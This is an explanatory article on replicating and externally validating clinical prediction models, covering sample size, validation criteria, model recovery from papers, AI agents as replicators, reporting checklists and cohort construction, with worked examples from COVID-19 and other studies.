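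Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 measures and recommend the C-statistic, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They advise against some popular measures, including accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are true cases. When they corrected ADNEX's underestimated risks, its calibration improved, but its accuracy and F1 score at the 10% threshold got worse. A team that had chosen either of those two measures as its standard would have rejected the correction.

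### How many patients a test needs

A small validation study can make a model look better or worse than it is. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of the ISARIC 4C model for COVID-19, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 got worse. They generated the outcomes from the model's own predictions, so its calibration was perfect by design. Even so, the calibration curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%.

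The usual rule of thumb, from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They prefer to choose a confidence interval width for each performance measure and calculate how many patients it requires. For ISARIC 4C, they assumed that 43% of patients would get worse and that the C-statistic would be 0.77.

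| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.1 | 347 |
| Standardised net benefit at a threshold of 30% | 0.2 | 407 |
| O:E ratio | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, including 408 who get worse. If the team expects 5% of patients to have missing data, it should recruit 999. Narrowing the interval for the slope to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and make the calibration curve only slightly more precise. Before paying for an existing dataset, a team can do the calculation in reverse to find out how precise the results would be. Casacchia and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,204 survey participants, and they had 2,348.

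Many studies fall well short of such numbers. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, a 2024 review, covered nine validation studies, seven of which had fewer than 100 admissions. In *External validation of predictive models for prolonged postoperative ileus following colorectal resection*, a May 2026 study, only 43 patients had the outcome, a slow return of bowel function after surgery. The researchers described their estimates as imprecise.

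Imprecision matters most when researchers conclude that there was "no significant drop". Suppose a published model has a C-statistic of 0.80, and two teams each get 0.76. The first team has 300 patients, 30 of them with the outcome, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.86 (calculated, like the second team's, with a standard approximation). The interval includes 0.80, so the team can truthfully report no significant drop, but its lower end is so far below 0.80 that the data do not rule out a large one. The second team has 4,000 patients, 400 of them with the outcome, and an interval from 0.73 to 0.79. This interval excludes 0.80, so the team has to report a significant drop, although it has much better evidence that the model still ranks patients fairly well.

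### Choosing among the criteria

The loosest criterion is that the replication reaches the same conclusion as the original study. Gan and colleagues met it in one sense, because a random forest again outperformed logistic regression. This criterion suits a claim about methods, but most papers contain several conclusions. Unless the team specifies beforehand which one it is testing, it can usually find one that held up.

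Many researchers judge success by comparing confidence intervals. Under one common rule, a model passes if the new interval for the C-statistic includes the original estimate. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, see no scientific basis for this rule. It favours small studies, as the two invented teams show, and it can fail a model that performs better in the new cohort. In the prediabetes study, the C-statistic rose from 0.763 to 0.787, but the model fails because the new interval, 0.768 to 0.805, excludes the original estimate. The model would pass if the rule only required the two studies' intervals to overlap, because the original interval reached 0.770.

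A margin fixed in advance accounts for sample size better. For example, the team might decide that the C-statistic may fall by at most 0.05. If the original value was 0.80, the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.75. Neither hypothetical team could then declare success, and the first would have to conclude that its study was too small to settle the question. With a margin of 0.10, the second team's model would pass.

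The margin is hard to justify. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, from 2025, cites a review of deep learning models that counted a fall of more than 0.10 as substantial and found one in almost a quarter of the studies. But there is no medical reason to choose 0.10 rather than 0.05. A C-statistic can also fall because the new patients are more like one another, so a fair margin would start from the value expected given the case mix. Margins for the O:E ratio are easier to defend, because doctors can say how large an error in the predicted risk would change their decisions.

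Requiring a C-statistic above 0.7 is even harder to justify. White and colleagues quote published scales that conflict, with 0.65 rated "poor" on one and "acceptable" on another. Riley and colleagues say that 0.6 might count as high where prediction is difficult. A cut-off for the C-statistic also leaves calibration unchecked. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, a review from August 2026, found that most models ranked new patients adequately, but the calibration slope was poor in the few cases where researchers had checked it.

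Comparing the model with the score that doctors already use is closer to the real decision. Both are tested on the same patients, so a difficult cohort affects both, and the Brier score becomes a fair measure. But the existing score may be very poor, so a new model can beat it and still do more harm than good.

Positive net benefit rules out that possibility, but it is not enough either, because treating everyone may have a higher net benefit. The breast cancer model had a positive net benefit at every threshold up to 79%, but below 38% it was no better than treating all the patients. The criterion should be that the model does better than treating everyone, treating nobody and using the existing score, at thresholds the team has chosen beforehand. Requiring the same net benefit as in the original study is unhelpful, since the maximum possible value equals the share of patients in the cohort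 who have the outcome.

For most replications, the best standard combines a few of these criteria. Suppose a hospital wants to use the invented heart failure model to decide which patients a nurse should visit. Its protocol might require an O:E ratio whose whole confidence interval lies between 0.8 and 1.25 and, at thresholds from 15% to 25%, a higher net benefit than visiting everyone, visiting nobody or following the current rule. The hospital would report the C-statistic but not use it to decide the result. The protocol should also allow for an undecided result, when an interval is too wide to show whether the model has passed.

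### What a validation can establish

The protocol also has to specify the patients in whom the model should succeed. Methodologists disagree about which patients make a test worthwhile and how much any test can prove.

The broadest view of validation accepts data from any new patients. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, quote a classic definition: validating a model means establishing that it "works satisfactorily" for patients other than those it was built on. Almost any new dataset can reveal that a model is overfitted. Riley and colleagues add that the more populations a model has worked in, the more likely it is to work in an untested one.

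Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that a test of a model is informative only about the population and setting it represents. Their example is T-MACS, a model for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, which was built in Manchester and also tested in Australia and New Zealand. That test is valuable to a hospital in Sydney, but Sperrin and colleagues consider it little evidence for one in London. They think researchers often choose a dataset because it is available, which can make the results misleading. They would run a validation study only after identifying a population in which someone might use the model.

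Their argument implies that careful internal validation may be enough if a hospital builds a model for its own patients from a large and representative set of its own records. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) makes the same exception for development data that are sufficiently representative.

A practical objection is that data from the right patients may not exist. Van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (2024), point out that researchers build many models in university hospitals, while ordinary hospitals, where the models might be most useful, have few suitable datasets. Sperrin and colleagues accept that researchers will sometimes have to use substitute data, but ask them to describe the "validation gap" between the patients a model is tested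 on and the patients it is intended for. Where possible, they also want researchers to give more weight to the test patients who resemble the intended ones.

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) measure how closely each new patient resembles those used to build the model, and report performance separately for similar and dissimilar patients. They tried this with Dutch data on deaths after a heart valve procedure. In several tests, a model that performed poorly overall did as well in some of these groups as it had in internal validation. In others, performance was acceptable overall but poor in a particular group. Testing a model in a population other than the target can therefore still be informative about the target population, provided that the two share enough similar patients.

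Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues go further and argue that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and the ways staff measure predictors and outcomes differ between places and change over time. Their best evidence comes from a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average C-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new cohort would probably fall, was 0.63 to 0.87. For the O:E ratio, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

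Van Calster and colleagues consider the objection that this standard is impossible to meet, asking whether a model is "never good enough". They answer that good, consistent results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring but would not guarantee good performance at a new hospital or in later years. The same is true of any medical evidence, including drug trials, so it is not a reason to distrust prediction models in particular. More usefully, they argue that a team should measure how much performance varies between places instead of giving a single verdict. *From bedside to bench*, a June 2026 article, also holds that no tool is ever "fully validated", but considers external validation essential for any model that people will use outside the place where it was built.

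Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose replacing external validation as the deciding test with "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Many models use predictors that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order, and Youssef and colleagues see no reason to expect these models to work everywhere. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In a longer version, *All models are local*, they cite a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of health record software. Epic reported C-statistics of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt the model to each hospital.

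A hospital with no suitable past data can run the model in "silent mode", recording predictions without showing them to doctors, and then use the results to adjust the model. It would need to keep some patients out of this adjustment and test the adjusted model on them, or the test would no longer be independent.

The title of their article overstates the disagreement. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, and a local test is a targeted validation as Sperrin and colleagues define it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a September 2026 review, suggests matching the test to the planned use. Local validation may be enough to show that a model performs well at one hospital, but a model intended for many hospitals needs testing across institutions.

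The strongest argument for keeping external validation is that a single hospital may have too few patients to validate a model alone. A hospital where 50 patients a year have the outcome would need about eight years to collect the 408 that Riley and colleagues calculated for ISARIC 4C, and by then the earliest records would be out of date. A smaller hospital would have to rely partly on results from elsewhere, and it also needs those results to choose which model to test.

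## Recovering a working model from a paper

Before testing a model, a team has to get it running. For a logistic regression, this may only mean copying a formula, but most of the papers that Arshi and colleagues sampled didn't include the complete formula. A random forest or neural network is too large to print, so the team needs a file containing the trained model. In both cases, the team also has to prepare each patient's data exactly as the developers did.

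### What a replicator needs

The table shows what can happen when a paper leaves out a detail. It uses the invented heart failure model, which predicts a 35% risk of returning to hospital for a 70-year-old with an emergency admission in the previous year.

| Missing detail | What a replicator might do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Take the weights from a table of odds ratios | The team can rank patients but not calculate their risks |
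| Preprocessing | Rescale age using the new patients' average instead of the original patients' | The 70-year-old's risk becomes 48% |
| Time window | Count emergency admissions in the previous two years instead of one | A 70-year-old last admitted 18 months ago gets a risk of 35% instead of 18% |
| Units | Enter a blood test in µmol/L when its weight is per mg/dL | Nearly every patient gets a risk of 100% |
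| Code lists | Include patients who have heart failure but came in for another reason | The formula is right, but the test covers different patients |
| Handling of missing values | Exclude patients with no earlier records, whom the developers had counted as having no earlier admission | The test leaves out everyone who is new to the hospital |
| Software version | Open the saved model in a newer version of the software | The file may not load, or may give different predictions |

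The preprocessing error needs some explanation. Many developers rescale a predictor before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average age was 75 and the standard deviation 10, the heart failure formula becomes:

linear predictor = −1.25 + 0.5 × (age − 75)/10 + 0.9 × (1 if there was an emergency admission, otherwise 0)

This gives the same risks as before. But if the paper lists only the weights, a replicator whose patients have an average age of 65 may subtract 65 from each patient's age instead of 75.

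The rescaling mistake is much harder to notice than a mistake with units, which produces absurd risks. It raises every patient's linear predictor by 0.5, so the ranking and the C-statistic stay the same, and the team would probably conclude that the model overestimates risk at its hospital. Authors could easily prevent this by publishing a few made-up patients with the model's predicted risk for each. A replicator who got different risks would then know that their copy of the model was wrong.

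Missing values are a particular problem with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Some gradient boosting software learns during training which branch a patient with a missing value should follow. Filling in missing values first is good practice with many other methods, but with this software it may send those patients down the wrong branch.

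Software versions matter most when the model runs on a company's computers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies that evaluated large language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up about 66% of the models in those studies. When a company retires such a model, outsiders have no copy to run, so they cannot repeat the study, however well the authors described it.

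### Working from the text alone

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested how closely they could replicate studies using only the published descriptions, and deliberately didn't contact the original researchers. They chose 28 studies that predicted deaths among intensive care patients using MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital. Because MIMIC is freely available, the main difficulty was working out which patients each study had included. They left out two studies whose rules for selecting patients were too complex to reproduce.

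The 28 studies contained 38 experiments. In half of them, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. It was usually larger, which suggests that the original researchers applied exclusions they didn't mention. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and Johnson and colleagues found 21,969.

Many papers didn't give the minimum length of stay or explain how they handled patients with several admissions. Others used ambiguous phrases. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and the two groups aren't identical. Several papers about deaths after discharge didn't mention excluding everyone who died in hospital but apparently did so, since their death rates were more than 10 percentage points lower than in the rebuilt cohorts. Some discrepancies may also come from the database,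 because a newer version of MIMIC took admission and discharge times from a different hospital system.

One of the closest matches in cohort size was for a study whose first-hand description ran to a full account in a PhD thesis by one of its authors. The published cohort had 10,066 patients and the rebuilt one had 10,696. But the death rate was 17% in the published cohort and about 6% in the rebuilt one, so either the patients or the definition of the outcome must have differed. A replicator should therefore compare the number of outcomes as well as the number of patients.

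Johnson and colleagues then trained simple models on the rebuilt cohorts. Logistic regression did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The rebuilt cohorts may have been easier to predict, so these results don't prove that the published models were poor. They do show that a published C-statistic means little when readers can't tell which patients it describes. Only three of the 28 papers came with open code.

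A replicator can also get a reassuring result without having recovered the model. In *Identifying Predictive Risk Factors for Future Cognitive Impairment Among Chinese Older Adults*, Sakal, Li and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three logistic models that predict which older people will develop cognitive impairment. No source code was available, so they followed the original papers' descriptions of how to prepare the data, derive the predictors and build the models. They used the Chinese Longitudinal Healthy Longevity Survey (CLHLS), which interviews older people in 23 provinces every two to three years. Of 4,047 participants who were unimpaired in 2011, 337 had become impaired by 2014.

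Sakal and colleagues refitted each model and tested it by cross-validation. All three models had a C-statistic of 0.80, close to the published values, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had rebuilt the models properly.

The match is weak evidence that the models were rebuilt correctly. The three models share only two predictors, age and the score on a memory and reasoning test at the start, yet their C-statistics were identical. A model with only demographic information, such as age, sex and education, scored 0.78, so a version with several predictors wrongly defined might also have scored about 0.80. One of the original models was also designed to predict impairment over six years, not three. Comparing the re-estimated weights with the published ones would have been a stricter check, and applying the published weights would have tested the original models directly. Sakal and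 colleagues did publish their own code, so the next team won't have to rebuild the models from a written description.

### When the code is available but the data differ

Shared code removes much of this guesswork, but it is written for one particular database, so using it on another still takes work. *The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) describes repeating a study of how likely people with diabetes were to be admitted to hospital after a positive COVID-19 test. The original study used records from Greater Manchester, which has 2.9 million people, and the replication used records for all 57 million people in England. The study examined risk factors rather than a prediction model, but the data preparation is much the same.

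Both datasets came from the National Health Service, linked GP records to hospital records, and were held in secure research environments, where approved researchers analyse patient data without taking it away. These similarities favoured replication, but small differences between the environments and the data sources still made it hard to repeat the original methods.

Williams and colleagues use the term "data reproducibility" for the ability to extract, clean and prepare data from a different database for a replication. They conclude that it remains a challenge "even with perfect code sharing". A line of code that selects a column called "admission date" is no help if the new database has two such columns, or none. They recommend that secure environments describe their data in a form computers can read, require researchers to share code, and support analysts. They also want common approval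 rules, so that researchers can send the same analysis to several environments without moving patient data.

### Moving a Long COVID model into All of Us

One project had most of what Williams and colleagues ask for. The model came from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools records from more than 84 US health care institutions. It uses gradient boosting to estimate the probability that a patient has Long COVID, symptoms that persist in some people after infection. The condition had no specific diagnosis code until October 2021, and many patients never received the code afterwards. The model therefore uses patterns in the rest of the record, such as frequent visits, breathlessness and fatigue, to help researchers find likely cases to study.

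In May 2022, the N3C team and All of Us set out to run the model on All of Us participants. Emily Pfaff of N3C and Hiral Master of All of Us described the work in a seminar published by RECOVER (2024), the US National Institutes of Health programme on Long COVID. All of Us doesn't allow anyone to download individual records from its cloud platform, so the model had to be run there. The N3C team shared its code and the trained model files. The two teams met every week or two, and the All of Us analysts could ask the developers about anything unclear.

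The analysts kept the trained model and rewrote the code around it. N3C's code used PySpark and Spark SQL, tools for processing data across many computers, while the All of Us platform required pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and Google's BigQuery database. The team did not have to redefine the predictors.

That was possible because both programmes had already converted their health records to OMOP, a common data model. OMOP specifies which tables a database must have, what their columns mean, and which standard code represents each diagnosis, drug and test. Breathlessness therefore has the same code and is in the same table in both databases, whatever software the patient's hospital uses. Without OMOP, the team would have had to match every predictor by hand, and the original model had 924 of them, according to *Immunological Mechanisms and Machine Learning Applications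 in Post-COVID-19 Syndrome*, a 2026 review.

More than 250,000 All of Us participants had shared their health records by the June 2022 data release. About 14,000 of them had a recorded COVID-19 diagnosis or positive test and met the other entry rules, including at least 145 days since the infection. About 9,000 had enough data on diagnoses and drugs for the model to run. The model gave 1,800 of them a probability of at least 75%, the cut-off the team used for Long COVID. Only 30 had the official diagnosis code, which was still new.

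The C-statistic was 0.72 in All of Us, compared with 0.83 in N3C. (The 2026 review gives 0.92 for the original version, but the N3C team later changed which patients it counted as having Long COVID.) The fall of 0.11 exceeds even a generous margin of 0.10. Pfaff, Girvin and colleagues (2023) nevertheless present the project as a success in *De-black-boxing health AI*, because they aimed to reproduce the trained model's output in a second environment. The project showed that another team could run the model on its own data, but not that the model identifies Long COVID equally well there.

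The size of the fall is also uncertain. If the 30 patients with the diagnosis code served as the true cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the C-statistic of about 0.62 to 0.82. Master pointed out that All of Us had records only from health care providers in the programme, so it would miss a COVID-19 diagnosis made elsewhere. OMOP can't fix that, because it standardises only the data a database contains. An error in the translated code could also lower the C-statistic. Running the old and new code on the same made-up patients would reveal such an error without exposing anyone's records.

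The work took three months. Pfaff said the restrictions on data access had slowed it down, and that she sometimes felt she could have fixed a problem much faster if she could have seen the All of Us data herself. The team then published the translated code on GitHub and as a workspace that any registered All of Us researcher can copy. In *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model*, other researchers applied the model to 17,755 All of Us participants and improved it by adding other kinds of data.

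Anyone who reuses the model has to check which version they have. Crosskey, McIntee, Preiss and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it because the original depended on the date of a patient's first recorded infection. By the time of the rebuild, many people were testing at home, which leaves no record, or had been infected more than once.

In *A machine learning model identifies patients in need of autoimmune disease testing*, researchers built a model on records from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and could apply it directly in All of Us because both used the same OMOP format and codes. Converting records to OMOP could in principle change who counts as having a disease. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* checked this for heart failure and found that the translated definitions selected similar patients before and after the conversion.

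### AI agents as replicators

Rebuilding an analysis from a paper takes a skilled person a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI agents, language models that can write and run code. *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on five highly cited papers based on a US database of patients at Alzheimer's research centres. A team of agents received each paper's abstract and methods section, a slightly newer version of the data, and descriptions of the relevant columns, which the researchers had picked out by hand.

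The five abstracts contained 35 findings. The agents approximately reproduced an average of 53% of the findings per paper, and 25 of the 35 findings (71%) overall. The overall figure is higher because the agents did better on papers with more findings. Both figures are generous. A yes-or-no finding counted as reproduced if the answer was the same, even when the numbers behind it were far apart. One paper reported that 72% of White and 58% of Black participants met certain criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents got 49% and 41%, but still received credit for finding that White participants met the criteria more often. The agents could also see the right answers, which were in the abstracts.

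The agents' most serious error was in choosing patients. Dobbins and colleagues had reminded them to apply each paper's entry rules first, but they guessed the cohort from the column names and the available data, so some of their results probably describe different people. The agents also left out steps, such as adjusting test scores for age, sex and education. Part of the problem was in the papers, two of which referred readers to earlier publications for important details of the methods.

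Newer language models do much better. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce 20 papers based on SEER, the US cancer registry database. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 separate claims and counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of the claims and came close on another 3.5%. Results for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

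The reasons for the 420 failures are more useful to a replicator than the success rate.

| Reason for failure | Claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable or since revised | 251 | 60% |
| Agent's own errors | 48 | 11% |
| Paper too vague to identify the analysis | 47 | 11% |
| Original software unavailable, so the agent used an approximation | 28 | 7% |
| Probable errors in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 5% |
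| Unknown | 26 | 6% |

Changes to the data caused many more of the failures than choosing the wrong cohort, which caused only 13. For example, the registry removed Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so researchers can no longer rebuild some older cohorts exactly. Liu and colleagues also had to collect population figures and manuals by hand before the agent could start.

The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the papers, data and scoring rules differed. Both tests were also closer to reruns than to tests on new patients, and most of the cancer papers reported trends and survival, not prediction models. An agent working with another hospital's records would face the problem that Williams and colleagues describe, and would need someone who knows those records to answer its questions. But authors could already use agents to check a draft, because if an agent can't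 get the right number of patients from the methods section and the original data, a human reader probably can't either.

### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for authors who develop or test a prediction model, whether they use regression or machine learning. It covers most of the details that a replicator needs. Authors should state where and when the data were collected, who was eligible, and how and when they measured each predictor and the outcome. They should explain how they cleaned the data, handled missing values and built the model. They should also state any restrictions on the model's use and provide it in full, for example as a formula, code or a file, so that others can make predictions for new patients.

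The checklist requires less detail about the material behind the model. Authors are asked to state whether their data and analysis code are available, and "not available" is an acceptable answer. No item specifically requires machine-readable code lists, exact software versions, or example patients with their predicted risks. A paper could therefore follow TRIPOD+AI and still leave a replicator to guess which diagnosis codes count as heart failure.

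PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for appraising such studies rather than a reporting checklist. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the answers to judge whether the results are likely to be biased and whether the study applies to the patients they are interested in. Vague reporting counts against a paper, because a reviewer who can't tell how the researchers handled missing values, for example, can't rule out bias. But the tool doesn't assess whether anyone else can run the model. A company could get a good rating by testing a secret model carefully and describing the test well, even if an independent team didn't have the information needed to reproduce the model.

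## Rebuilding the cohort

Once the model runs, the team has to choose the patients to test it on and the date from which to predict. These choices can noticeably raise or lower the C-statistic even though the model stays the same.

### Who enters

Doctors can only apply an entry rule that uses facts known at the index date. Researchers working with old records also know how each case ended, and can easily use that knowledge by accident. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* (El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) tested four models on 1,634 US veterans and excluded patients who stayed in hospital for less than 24 hours. Doctors could not apply that rule when a patient arrived, and it removes people who died within hours or soon went home. Outcomes in both groups are probably easy to predict, so the rule may have made the models look worse than they would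 be in practice.

A replicator also needs to know whether the original researchers counted patients or admissions. *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model* (Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) used data on 128,328 admissions of 87,293 patients at a New York hospital. Of these patients, 6,501 (7%) had a later death on record, but they accounted for 16,004 (12%) of the admissions. A replicator who counts admissions when the original researchers counted patients will therefore find a higher death rate in the same data, and the sickest patients, who return most often, will have more influence on the C-statistic.

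### The index date

The index date should be when someone would use the model. If researchers set it later, the model usually ranks patients better because the signs of an outcome become clearer as it approaches, but doctors would have less time to act on the prediction.

*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested the models on 411 adults with COVID-19 at a London hospital, using measurements from within 24 hours of arrival. The C-statistics were generally lower the further ahead the models had to predict. Removing patients who had got worse within four hours of arrival also lowered the C-statistics overall.

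Two cohorts can have the same definition of the index date and still start at different stages of an illness. The median veteran in El-Solh and colleagues' study of four models reached hospital 7.8 days after falling ill. In the original cohort for one of those models, the median was 5.0 days among survivors. El-Solh and colleagues consider this one possible reason the models had C-statistics of 0.77 to 0.92 in their original patients but only 0.63 to 0.72 in the veterans.

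### A COVID-19 model built on patients' last blood tests

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19*, wanted to help crowded hospitals decide which patients needed attention first. They built their model on 375 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, China, of whom 174 died. From more than 80 candidate predictors they selected three blood markers:

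- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), which damaged tissue releases, with a cut-off of 365 U/L
- C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, with a cut-off of 41.2 mg/L
- lymphocytes as a share of white blood cells, with a cut-off of 14.7%

The final model is a single decision tree that uses these cut-offs. In 29 further patients, all severely ill, it predicted death or survival correctly for 27.

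Most patients had several blood tests during their stay, but Yan and colleagues used only the last one, to train the model and for this test. The last sample tends to come from the final days of life if the patient died, and from shortly before discharge, when the patient has largely recovered, if they survived. Three patients' results arrived one or two days after they had died or gone home.

Suppose two hypothetical patients arrive with LDH levels of 340 and 330. Two weeks later, the first is dying and has a level of 900, while the second is about to go home and has a level of 210. A cut-off of 365 separates the two patients when applied to their last samples, but not when applied to the samples taken on arrival, which are all a doctor has when deciding whom to treat first.

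Yan and colleagues also tested the model on earlier samples. Across all 1,751 complete samples, it was right about 90% of the time, and they estimated that it could predict the outcome about nine days ahead on average. The journal version, *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, covers 485 patients and gives a lead of more than ten days. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Of the 1,751 samples, 1,523 came from the patients used to build the model, and the 90% combines early samples with late ones. For the severely ill group, the researchers measured the lead time by counting back from the outcome for as long as every prediction was right. A doctor doesn't yet know the outcome, so can't tell when such a run has begun.

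When Gupta and colleagues applied the three markers at admission, the C-statistic for death in hospital was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67), hardly better than chance. Age alone had a C-statistic of 0.76.

The timing of the blood tests is probably not the only reason for this poor result. Only 183 of the 411 London patients had LDH measurements, so Gupta and colleagues estimated the rest statistically. However, the model performed similarly when they used only patients with complete data. Its three cut-offs sort patients into just a few groups, which limits how well it can rank them. The patients and their treatment also differed between London and Wuhan.

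Another Chinese model also uses LDH and lymphocytes, together with age and oxygen saturation, but its developers used measurements taken at admission. Its C-statistic fell from 0.98 in a second Chinese hospital to 0.76 in London, so a model can lose a lot of performance even without the last-sample problem. It still ranked the London patients much better than the three-marker model did. The cleanest way to measure the effect of timing would be to apply the three-marker model to the first and last samples of the same patients.

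### Starting from the outcome or from the admission

Major and colleagues tested the effect of the index date more directly. They trained two random forests to predict whether a hospital patient would die or enter hospice care within a year, which could help doctors offer palliative care earlier. Both models were built from admissions between 2013 and 2016 and used the same kinds of predictors.

For the outcome-anchored model, the researchers started from each patient's death, or from the last contact with the hospital if no death was recorded, and kept the one admission closest to 12 months earlier. They copied this approach, including a requirement for a year of earlier records, from a published study of palliative care. This approach discarded about three-quarters of the admissions. For the admission-anchored model, they started from each admission and followed the patient forwards, so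 a patient could appear several times.

They then applied both models to the same 17,868 admissions from 2017. These included patients with little recorded history and patients who died within days of arriving. The table gives the results.

| | Outcome-anchored | Admission-anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions used for training | 12,272 | 57,747 |
| Share followed by death or hospice care within a year | 6.0% | 8.5% |
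| C-statistic, random test set chosen by the same rule | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| C-statistic, 2016 test set chosen by the same rule | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| C-statistic, realistic 2017 cohort | 0.832 | 0.883 |

On the random test sets, the models look almost equally good. In the realistic cohort, the admission-anchored model is better by 0.05. Major and colleagues attribute this advantage to that model's larger training set, which had nearly five times as many admissions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 0.05 comes from the choice of index date. Training another admission-anchored model on a random 12,272 admissions would have shown this.

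The fall within each column is more informative because it compares a model with itself, which holds the training set size constant. Between the random test set and the realistic cohort, the C-statistic fell by 0.063 for the outcome-anchored model and by 0.022 for the other. The change of year was the same for both models, so most of the extra fall probably reflects how unusual the outcome-anchored test patients were. A published C-statistic from an outcome-anchored cohort is likely to be too high for ordinary patients.

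Even the 2017 cohort was not fully realistic. The hospital had 29,382 admissions that year, but Major and colleagues removed patients they could not follow for a year, except those known to have died. This raised the share with the outcome (death or hospice care within a year) to 13.7%. If none of the removed patients had the outcome, the true share was 8.3%.

Someone replicating an outcome-anchored study should consider building two cohorts. One would follow the paper's rule, to check whether the published result holds in similar conditions. The other would start from the moment when the model is meant to be used. If the model performs well only in the first cohort, the weaker result in the second is more likely due to the original design than to the new hospital.

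### Look-back and follow-up

Predictors come from the look-back period, a span of time before the index date. A replicator has to check that the records cover this period. Major and colleagues had data from 2011 onwards but used only admissions from 2013, so that patients' histories had time to build up.

In the invented heart failure model, an emergency admission in the previous year raises a 70-year-old's risk from 18% to 35%. Suppose a new hospital's electronic records begin in January 2018 and the team includes patients discharged that March. An emergency admission from the previous autumn would be missing, so the model would give a 70-year-old who had one a risk of 18% instead of 35%. Requiring a full year of records would prevent this error, but it would also exclude people who have just moved to the area or rarely see a doctor.

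Follow-up has to be long enough for the outcome to happen and be recorded. Yan and colleagues ended their study on 20 February 2020, when their database covered more than 3,000 patients but most outcomes were still unknown. They analysed only patients who had already died or recovered. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, found this practice in several early studies. They think it partly explains why the share of patients who died ranged from 8% to 59% across six studies of mortality models.

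Suppose that, of 100 patients, 10 have died by the end of the study, 30 have gone home and 60 are still in hospital. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 25%. If six of those 60 die later, the true rate is 16%. A model trained on the 40 finished cases would overestimate risk on average. Its C-statistic would probably also be too high, because people who die or recover quickly tend to be the clearest cases.

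The length of follow-up affects calibration more predictably than ranking. El-Solh and colleagues tested one model's predictions of death within 14, 21 and 28 days and found C-statistics of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69. But more patients die within 28 days than within 14, so comparing 14-day predictions with 28-day deaths would make even a perfect model appear to underestimate risk.

Recorded outcomes also depend on whether follow-up continues after discharge. Gupta and colleagues checked national health service records for later deaths, which gave them more than 30 days of follow-up for every patient. A team with only one hospital's records would count a patient who died at home the week after discharge as a survivor.

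### What counts as the outcome

Even death can be hard to define in health records. Major and colleagues combined the hospital's records with a purchased national death file. They also counted discharge to a hospice as an outcome, because they often lost track of hospice patients and never found a date of death. A replicator who counted only confirmed deaths would find fewer outcomes among equally ill patients.

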